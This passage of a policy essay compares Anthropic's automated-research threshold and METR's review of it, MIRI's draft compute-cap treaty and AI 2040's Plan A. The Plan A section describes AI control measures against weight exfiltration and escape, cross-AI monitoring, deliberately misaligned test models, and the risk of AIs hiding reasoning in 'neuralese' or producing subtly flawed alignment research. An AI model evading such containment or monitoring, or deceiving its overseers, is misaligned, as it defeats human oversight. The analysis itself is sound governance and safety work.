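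Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A company at the threshold would therefore increase its effective compute about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

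In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed the same, for example because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. The decision fits the stated purpose of detecting runaway improvement, but it also made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic was getting close to it.

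METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this threshold more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how employees used the models, which METR criticized for its small sample and the way it framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

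The next report, in August, said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

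METR published this review on November 5 with its larger assessment, which put Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold. For that assessment, Lorica reports, METR examined performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models or internal systems. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its range of estimates for Anthropic extended both above and below a threshold of two. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about them.

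Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and it warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had said in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

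The declaration did not automatically stop anything. Under version 3.4, if a model is highly capable, Anthropic's promises about competitors apply, and it must get outside review if it removes important information from the public risk report. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not such a model. If the next model is, Anthropic must delay it only if the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Under the 2023 commitment, reaching a threshold of this kind would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards or stop.

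### The delay of at least six weeks

Twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that it needed the extra time mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, so it announced the delay when it had new shareholders to satisfy.

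The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to a gate since it dropped the commitment to pause, because it will not start the next stage of training until its safeguards improve. January is the earliest starting date, and Lotz reports that Anthropic will postpone the run further if necessary. The company will decide for itself whether it has met the higher standard.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by far less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median postponement of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and expects a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is also trying out, if the company maintains it while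 AI takes over more of the research.

The estimate is so low because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and further train models that are already pretrained. They may even have more computing power for this, since the large run is not using it. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they learned in those weeks. The resulting model should therefore be better than one started in November, which would make up for most of the lost time. felipecalerof also estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of research computing, so postponing one run would probably leave most of the research unaffected.

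The delay could still give Anthropic time to improve its security before the new weights exist, which would leave thieves less chance to copy them. The forecast does not measure that benefit, but it does show that a ceiling on pretraining alone is a weak way to slow a company whose progress comes increasingly from AI-assisted research.

Outsiders cannot easily check what the delay changed. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. A second reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators may be able to tell whether the large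 run would otherwise have started in November.

### When a company can rewrite its own test

Critics object that a company can change a test it sets for itself. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The revisions lengthened the testing interval, removed the buffer, narrowed a security standard and ended the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and some are good. But a developer under commercial pressure will more easily see faults in a rule that is about to restrict it, and the public cannot tell whether a given change came from better understanding or from that pressure.

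Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning the race. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many close observers regard version 3.0 as a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust any safety promises from AI companies. Version 3.0's effect on other developers may matter more than its effect on Anthropic. The post questions why any other company should make such a promise if the company best known for one could not keep it.

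Companies have not always excused themselves. OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, although it could have waited because it had just concluded that its newest model fell short. Making that declaration in a prospectus may have helped, because investors can sue over misleading statements there. A voluntary safety policy does not by itself give outsiders a similar remedy.

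Anthropic mainly defends voluntary rules as a way to develop practices that other companies and lawmakers can adopt. Its announcement of version 3.0 mentions California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which all draw on ideas from company frameworks. Amodei calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

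Good evidence supports part of this defense, since other companies did publish frameworks and governments began to require them. But Anthropic describes those governments as requiring developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A duty to stop when safeguards are missing is a much stronger rule, and Anthropic dropped its own version before such a duty had become standard practice. A law that held companies to their published promises could lead them to promise less.

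Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy for another reason. He argues that by staying at the front to influence other companies, Anthropic also pushes them to develop AI faster, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company has more influence on the others. Neither measures the two effects, so weighing them is a matter of judgment.

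Outside review may be the most useful practice for lawmakers to copy. METR found the figure of 1.97 only because Anthropic had given it the private report, and the public version alone would have left readers more reassured. But version 3.4 requires such a review only after Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Unless the Trust asks, no one else is entitled to check until the company judges that it has crossed the threshold. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, subject to confidentiality, but they cannot stop a training run.

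## MIRI's draft treaty: a low compute ceiling and the conditions for lifting it

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a treaty that would cap training compute far below what frontier developers already use. No date or test result would raise the ceiling automatically. Government inspectors could stop a training run, a power that Anthropic's outside reviewers lack.

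*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think companies are likely to build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Some writers call this Plan S, in contrast to AI 2040's Plan A, which is a planned rise in capability under a US-China agreement.

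### Limits on training and chips

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer must submit its code and data for review, use only listed techniques, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

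A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computing to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using all of these models, including the best ones, but would limit new models to less computing than these used.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that capping capability would be preferable, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. The treaty therefore limits training FLOP, which the developer can estimate beforehand. The paper also says that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, and it calls the threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty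 begins.

The treaty would back the training limits with a rule on chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone who stayed below the cluster limit could break the training ban only very slowly.

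Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned level in 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. A higher ceiling would be easier to police because breaking it would take more chips. The drafters knew this but gave it little weight because they worried more about setting the ceiling too high.

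To catch violations, the treaty would track new chips from the factory, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and allow inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. These inspections would need the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To partly make up for this, both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the treaty's technical staff learn. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, other members of the treaty could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centers.

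### Who may change the thresholds

A Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty from day to day. It could test models trained within the limits to learn how much capability a given amount of computing now produces, and propose new thresholds on that basis. Each Executive Council member could veto a change. The technical body could also permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

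These powers can be used to raise or lower thresholds, but the emergency procedure mainly favors tightening. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the change can last up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval.

The drafters see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It also means that China or the United States alone could prevent a lowered threshold from staying in force beyond thirty days. This matters because a given number of FLOP doesn't always produce the same capability.

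### A flat cap on FLOP is a rising ceiling on capability

Suppose better algorithms and training data cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a training run at a fixed cap of *C* FLOP can reach a capability that would have required *C* × *a*^*t* FLOP at the start.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three per year, an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues based on models from 2012 to 2023. After three years at that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that originally took 10^24 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The capability allowed under a fixed compute cap therefore rises over time, at a rate nobody has chosen.

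The true rate may be much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the older estimate mostly leaves out.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years, in FLOP at the start | Years until it matches an original run of 10^26 FLOP | Cap that would hold capability steady after three years (FLOP) |
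|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 8.0 × 10^24 | 6.6 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3× (the drafters' figure) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.2 | 8.0 × 10^18 |

Other estimates disagree widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of about three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by one of the treaty's drafters, estimates 16 to 60 times, using models from 2023 to 2025. Ho attributes much of the disagreement to poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and some trend lines are based on a handful of models. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year but is too weak for a more exact figure.

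Past rates might also be a poor guide to progress under a cap, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the thesis that a few such improvements account for the vast majority of apparent algorithmic progress in the first stage of training. If so, much of the measured progress came from building larger models, and a fixed cap would slow further progress. But the experiments behind this thesis used no more than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's ceiling.

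Better training data would still help under a cap, and Ho thinks it may explain most of the past gains. One method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Since the treaty would leave stronger models in use, developers could distill them into new models while staying within the cap. Inspectors could refuse to approve distillation for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller runs would need no approval.

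The drafters expected the treaty to take effect one or two years after they proposed it, and they set the ceiling low partly to allow for progress in the meantime. By Ho's best guess, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 can do what took 10^25 a year earlier. To keep the capability level they originally chose, the drafters would now have to propose a ceiling of about 10^23.

Lowering the cap every year would work only for a while. Under the drafters' assumption, the largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink threefold each year, from 16 H100s to about 5, then 2, then less than one. After about three and a half years, the limit would be a third of an H100, which MIRI says is roughly as powerful as a good consumer PC. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

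### Limits on research

The treaty would therefore also restrict research. It would cover training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, and methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites. It would also cover more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capability.

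Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovered it. They note that no court has settled whether this is constitutional.

The drafters argue that enforcement is feasible mainly because few people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organizations that might hide forbidden projects. They are less confident about catching a few researchers who work on a new approach with ordinary computers.

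Even slow gains in algorithmic efficiency would add up over the decades for which the drafters want to be prepared. If secret or accidental discoveries still improved efficiency by 50% each year, then after ten years a training run at the cap could do what would take 58 times as much compute today. The technical body would need to detect these gains in its tests, and both countries would have to accept a lower threshold.

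Counting researchers is also less useful once AI does much of the research. The drafters thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to substantially advance superintelligence. A year later, METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this assumption look doubtful. A small team could use existing models to do forbidden research on chips that the treaty lets it run.

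The draft lets inspectors require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. But applying that power widely would also end many of the permitted uses that make the treaty easier to accept. The drafters warned that controls on running AI would have to be more invasive than controls on training it.

### What would end the halt

The treaty has no end date, and none of its articles contains a test for lifting the ban. The accompanying paper suggests several conditions:

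- a strong field of alignment research, with years of success at solving its problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. If negotiators wrote these conditions into the treaty, the ceiling would become evidence-contingent. As drafted, the ceiling is discretionary, because the United States and China could raise it whenever both agreed, even without safety evidence, or refuse to raise it after every suggested condition had been met.

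Outsiders could easily check some of these conditions, such as whether a joint project existed and how secure it was. A record of success in alignment research is harder to interpret, because it would come from weaker systems. Scher and colleagues expect that much harder problems will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, even a long record of success might not cover the most important problems, and reviewers would have to judge how far it applied to a system nobody had built.

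The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the work. Governments could measure public support with polls or referendums, though they would first have to agree on which countries count, how to word the question and how large a majority is enough.

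Judging whether there is a scientific consensus would require similar choices. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. That is not a consensus on safety, but the Statement gives no threshold for one. Someone would also have to decide whether to count researchers whose employers would profit from lifting the ban. A consensus would still be a prediction, and it could be wrong for the same reason that a good record with weaker systems could be misleading.

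The compute caps that physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* are much easier to check. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, he would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^20 FLOP per second. Licensing or monitoring would begin at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second. The speed cap is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and a system running at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

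Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, a run at MIRI's cap after three years would be equivalent to a run at Aguirre's cap at the start. Better algorithms would weaken his cap too, so it would need either regular reductions or limits on research. An inspector with access to the chips could tell whether a developer had exceeded either of his limits, but these numbers do not show when it would be safe to raise them. The conditions that are easiest to verify, such as a FLOP count or a vote, provide the least evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe.

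### Whether an unreachable test is a permanent ban

The treaty might make the conditions for ending the halt harder to meet, and so become an unintended permanent ban. Safety researchers could not study new models more capable than today's or use them as assistants. Either leading country could also veto the end of the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it expected to lose the race that followed.

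Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the world should prepare for a long halt. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. An agreement without an end date still lets leaders end the halt early if they conclude that a shorter one is acceptable. The drafters expect superintelligence eventually, and the last of the six stages in their plan is to develop it safely.

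They also doubt that more capable AI would solve the problem sooner. Early human-level systems might not be good enough at alignment research, or trustworthy enough to do it, and building stronger ones would add to the danger. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could safely get useful research from AI well beyond today's models but not yet superintelligent. Someone who thinks this is possible will see the low ceiling as an obstacle to meeting the treaty's conditions.

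The drafters' reply is a good reason not to set an end date, but a weaker one for including no test in the articles for lifting the ceiling. They describe the exact conditions as open to debate, which is fair for a first draft, but a treaty could at least require its members to examine the safety evidence at set intervals. They could do so at the review conferences planned for every three years.

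The halt could also end too soon. AI 2040, quoted in *Executive summary*, argues that even a well-implemented Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race. It favors versions that admit from the start that the deal will end, and use the first several years to plan what comes next. Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement might fail, and that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the treaty.

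A collapse of the treaty would be especially dangerous because it allows chip production to continue, subject to any limits the Executive Council sets, which would create an overhang in computing power. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China comply. The drafters mention but do not include stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. They also considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

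## AI 2040's Plan A: a planned rise in capability under a US-China agreement

Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let AI keep improving during a US-China agreement, up to limits that the two countries raise together. MIRI's treaty would instead stop AI development and leave later negotiators to decide how to restart it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Plan A's release on July 9 and summarized its authors' view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

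The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story ending in 2040. Its six authors recommend the policy but don't expect governments to adopt it, though they present the consequences in the story as predictions of what the policy would do. They chose this form because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. In the story, the American government makes the choices the authors recommend, while other governments pursue their own interests. Under the agreement, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of about 2030. Writing such a story can expose gaps in a plan, but the story is weak evidence that the plan would work, because the authors decide how each crisis turns out.

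### What the Consortium permits at each stage

The story's president proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts. China shares the American fears about disruption and loss of control, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes a first year of crude but easily checked measures. Chip factories and the owners of large data centers declare their major sales and purchases. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100). Nobody may train new models, but companies can keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing. Most other countries then join, and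 the members call themselves the Consortium.

Training resumes in 2030. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a "moving capabilities ceiling" that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Alexander wrote some passages of the scenario, but the post gives only his own opinions. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but have little say. The ceiling rises through the human range until 2035, when AI equals or outperforms the top experts in every field. The Consortium then holds the ceiling at that level.

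| Period in the story | What companies may do | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Run existing models, but train no new ones | Declarations of chips, foreign inspectors, and devices that detect training |
| 2030 to 2034 | Train more capable models, up to the shared ceiling | Monitored data centers, published research, and a safety case |
| 2035 to 2039 | Use AI at the level of top experts, but build nothing more capable | Containment strong enough to hold such AI even if it is misaligned |
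| From 2040 | Move carefully toward superintelligence | Strong evidence that the existing AIs are aligned, then a method that also works for superintelligence |

Until the hold ends, the safety case relies mainly on control, which means showing that an AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it had bad aims. According to Alexander, the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report suspicious actions to people. Researchers would also deliberately build misaligned models under strict conditions, measure how well they can hack or manipulate, and make sure that these skills are not enough to escape.

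The closest thing to a gate in Alexander's account is this comparison between an AI's measured skill and the strength of its containment. Stronger containment raises the ceiling, much as better safeguards did under Anthropic's original policy. But Alexander accepts that none of these precautions would contain a superintelligence, and Hamamoto reports that safety cases relying on control start to reach their limits in the story's 2035. The ceiling therefore stops rising at about the highest capability level at which the authors think control could work.

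To go further, people need evidence about the AIs' aims, and the AIs would do most of the research to produce it. Alexander calls this a bootstrapping problem. The early work would try to turn merely contained AIs into ones people can trust to do honest alignment research, after which billions of them could work on the rest. This sequence is weakest at the start, when a top-expert AI might produce research that looks right but contains a subtle flaw. Containment would not help, because people would adopt the flawed method themselves.

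### Which dates could move

The Consortium's first principle is to slow down whenever that is necessary for high confidence in safety, so Plan A's ceiling depends on safety evidence. The dates are mostly the authors' forecasts of when the conditions would be met. Training restarts in 2030 because they think the necessary monitoring equipment could be ready within a year or two. The hold begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, which they expect in 2035. If control stopped working at a lower level, the hold would have to begin earlier.

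The length of the hold is also uncertain. It lasts five years in the story, while Alexander writes of spending about ten on alignment and other problems. He adds that the story moves to superintelligence soon after 2040 "for narrative flow". By then, people have given some final powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AIs they trust, to stop anyone from misusing those powers. He thinks that if these AIs needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should wait.

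However, Alexander explains that delay before that handover is risky. Arms agreements do not last forever. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China might also have hidden about 1.5% of its computing power, which the AI Futures Project calculates could produce a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment that inspectors could not find. Alexander concludes that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

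The plan therefore has both an informal deadline and a standard of evidence, and the two may conflict, as in Gan's model of fixed dates and fixed risk. The conflict would be worst during the hold, when the agreement would be several years old, any hidden project would be well advanced, and the Consortium would need its strongest evidence yet. If that evidence were late, leaders would have to either accept weaker evidence or rely on the agreement for longer than its designers thought safe.

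### Why the Consortium prefers computing to algorithms

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the fixed compute limit in MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, the Consortium instead restrains algorithmic progress and gets most capability gains from larger training runs, so officials can set the pace by deciding how much compute to allow.

The main reason, as Hamamoto explains, is that people can switch off a data center but cannot recall an algorithm once it leaks. Suppose a more capable model turned out to be dangerous. The Consortium could take away the extra computing if the model's ability came from using ten times as much, but if it came from a more efficient training method, anyone who knew the method could rebuild the model.

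Progress from more computing power may also be easier to supervise. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. Developers might get more capability from the same chips with "neuralese", reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. Tom Davidson makes the most detailed objection to this part of the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, but he agrees that growth through computing is probably safer for this reason.

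The Consortium would enforce the policy by opening research to inspection. Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, explained the arrangement to Lawfare in August. Companies would serve customers from one kind of data center, with no more surveillance than today. Slow connections between the chips would make these centers very inefficient for training. Research and training would take place elsewhere, and monitors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would log the activity and publish it.

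Kokotajlo argues that a small regulator might lack expertise or be influenced by the companies, whereas publication lets scientists everywhere judge whether a new method is safe. Outside reviewers would no longer depend on a company for access, as METR did at Anthropic. Publication should also weaken the race for better algorithms, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself. The companies would still keep their frontier models' weights secret, because a hidden project could use published weights and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

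Publishing methods would give a hidden project the world's best algorithms. The plan accepts this risk on the assumption that such a project would lack the chips to use them well. The private data centers are another weak point. A top-expert AI running there could invent new algorithms without any training, so someone would have to monitor how customers use the most capable models, which is hard to do while preserving their privacy.

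Someone must also decide which discoveries to allow, and this takes much more judgment than counting chips. In Davidson's account, companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the Consortium then rules on which are too dangerous to use. A new set of training data might make a model more pleasant to talk to and slightly more capable. Regulators could disagree in good faith about whether it breaks the rules, and each would be tempted to be lenient with its own country's companies.

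### Tradable limits on growth

The agreement would slow progress toward superintelligence but still allow an economic boom. In the story, according to Hamamoto, AIs and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Once machines do most of the work, the labor force can grow as fast as factories can build chips and robots. Kokotajlo expects countries to respond by limiting growth to something like one doubling a year. At today's rate of 3% a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double.

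The limit works through cap and trade, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Governments fix a total, issue permits for that amount, and let companies buy and sell them. A cap on computing power restrains the economy because computing power determines how many AI workers can run at once. The scenario's cap also covers robots, and it lets production of robots and computing power grow fourfold a year. US output grows more slowly, by a little over 80% a year from 2033, presumably because land, raw materials and human decisions do not multiply as quickly. Permit fees pay for a dividend to every American adult, which Hamamoto puts at $45,000 in 2032.

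Governments would want such limits partly because small differences in growth soon become large differences in power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to China's would grow by a factor of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 each year, and by 1.25^10, or about ninefold, over ten years. The Consortium would confine AI-run industry to monitored zones for the same reason.

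This part of Plan A is a rate limit, but it avoids two of the usual problems because a newcomer with no chips can buy permits, and countries negotiate their shares of the total instead of having them set by what they already owned. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of computing and robots, China gets 20% and everyone else gets 45%. Agreeing on those shares would probably be among the hardest parts of the negotiation.

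The growth forecast is disputed. Hamamoto quotes the economics writer James Pethokoukis, who seriously doubts that an economy could realistically grow by 50% in one year. If he is right, a limit of one doubling a year would never restrict anyone. The cap on computing could still matter for safety, because it would slow the accumulation of chips that could train a superintelligence.

### Davidson's objection: a faster race if the deal collapses

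Davidson compares the new data centers to dry tinder in the path of a fire. The agreement restrains software from about 2030, but chips keep accumulating, which recreates the overhang problem on a larger scale. If the agreement then collapsed, AI could improve itself much faster than it would have without a deal, because researchers and their AIs could run far more experiments at once.

His arithmetic uses the AI Futures Project's figures. In the scenario, the world's computing grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply computing by a little over 100. A fourth such year and six years at 0.2 orders of magnitude multiply it by almost 100 again, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold by 2040.

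The group also estimates that an intelligence explosion, a rapid chain of AI-driven improvements to AI, goes about five times faster with ten times the computing power. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase would make it 625 times faster (5^4), which Davidson rounds to 600. Kokotajlo guessed a lower figure in the Lawfare interview, about three times faster for each tenfold increase.

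| When the deal collapses | Growth in computing since 2030 | Speed-up at 5× per tenfold | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year | Speed-up at 3× per tenfold | Time for the same explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25× | 15 days | 9× | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625× | 14 hours | 81× | 4.5 days |

These figures are rough. At Davidson's rate, the speed-up in 2040 would be about 240-fold if computing grew at the low end of the scenario's range after 2034, and about 1,600-fold at the high end. Nobody knows whether the relation holds over a 10,000-fold increase, and it may well weaken, since some experiments take time no matter how many chips are available. But the objection does not depend on the exact numbers, because even at Kokotajlo's rate, a year of change would take less than a week in 2040.

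A starting figure of a full year may even be generous to the plan. Hamamoto's summary puts top-expert AI in late 2030 and superintelligence in early 2031 if there is no agreement. Under Plan A, companies would already have top-expert AI by 2035, so a race that began then would start only a few months from superintelligence.

If computing has a smaller effect on research speed, a collapse would be less sudden, but the Consortium would have less time before a hidden project succeeds. The authors expect a hidden project to have about a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. If each tenfold reduction in computing makes research five times slower, the project would need about 11 years to make a year's progress. If each reduction makes research only three times slower, it would need about 5 years.

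Davidson points to two further kinds of tinder. One is the growing stock of published algorithms that the Consortium has banned, all of which a country could start using at once if it left the deal. The other is the growing number of companies and countries able to start a rapid explosion. Any of them might decide to move first for fear that another was about to try.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If an ordinary race would almost certainly end in human extinction, a failed agreement that speeds up the race adds little risk. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could create a new danger.

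A race in 2038 would also start with eight more years of published safety research than a race in 2030, and with much more computing power for continuing that research. Hamamoto reports an estimate that Plan A provides 100 billion H100-equivalent-years for safety work, 200,000 times the 500,000 available in a race at nearly full speed. The same chips would support the safety research and create the overhang, so whether building them is wise depends largely on how likely the deal is to last until the research is finished.

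### Whether countries would destroy the new computing

AI 2040 proposes making the new data centers easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would have kill switches for the other's new data centers. In case somebody sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its new centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each owner would rather wreck its chips than let its rival capture them, so both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had when the agreement began.

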